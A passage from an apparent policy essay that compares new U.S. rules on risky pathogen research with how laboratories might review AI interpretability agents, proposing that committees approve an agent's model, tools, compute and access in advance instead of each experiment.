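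The categories depend on what an experiment could produce. A team led by an NIH scientist recreated the 1918 virus in 2012, and under the new policy a similar project would get no federal money, however good the reasons for it. This counts against the purpose rule, because a declared aim doesn't separate the acceptable projects from the others. Nearly everyone who works with dangerous pathogens can name a medical benefit, just as nearly everyone who studies a model's internals can name a safety benefit.

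Judging research by its possible results also has drawbacks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes that some supporters of tighter regulation fear its wording will cause confusion. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain suspended. Interpretability teams could face similar delays under a vague rule based on effects.

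The policy also covers only federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a law to cover private work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules on screening synthetic DNA orders. The gap would be far larger in AI, because private companies build the frontier models. A condition on grants would bind university researchers who study small models but not the companies whose agents cause the most concern.

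Prior review is the part of the biological system that seems most worth copying, but it would have to work differently for interpretability agents. A biologist can describe a planned experiment to a committee, but an interpretability agent decides on its next experiment after seeing the last result, so nobody can list its experiments in advance. There are also too many to review one by one. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls to explain six circuits, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each call would need more than 1,000 hours.

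A committee could instead review which model the agent may study, which tools it has, how much computing time it gets, and who may read its findings. The agent could then run any number of experiments within those limits. If it later needed something outside them, such as permission to save an edited model, the laboratory would have to apply again.
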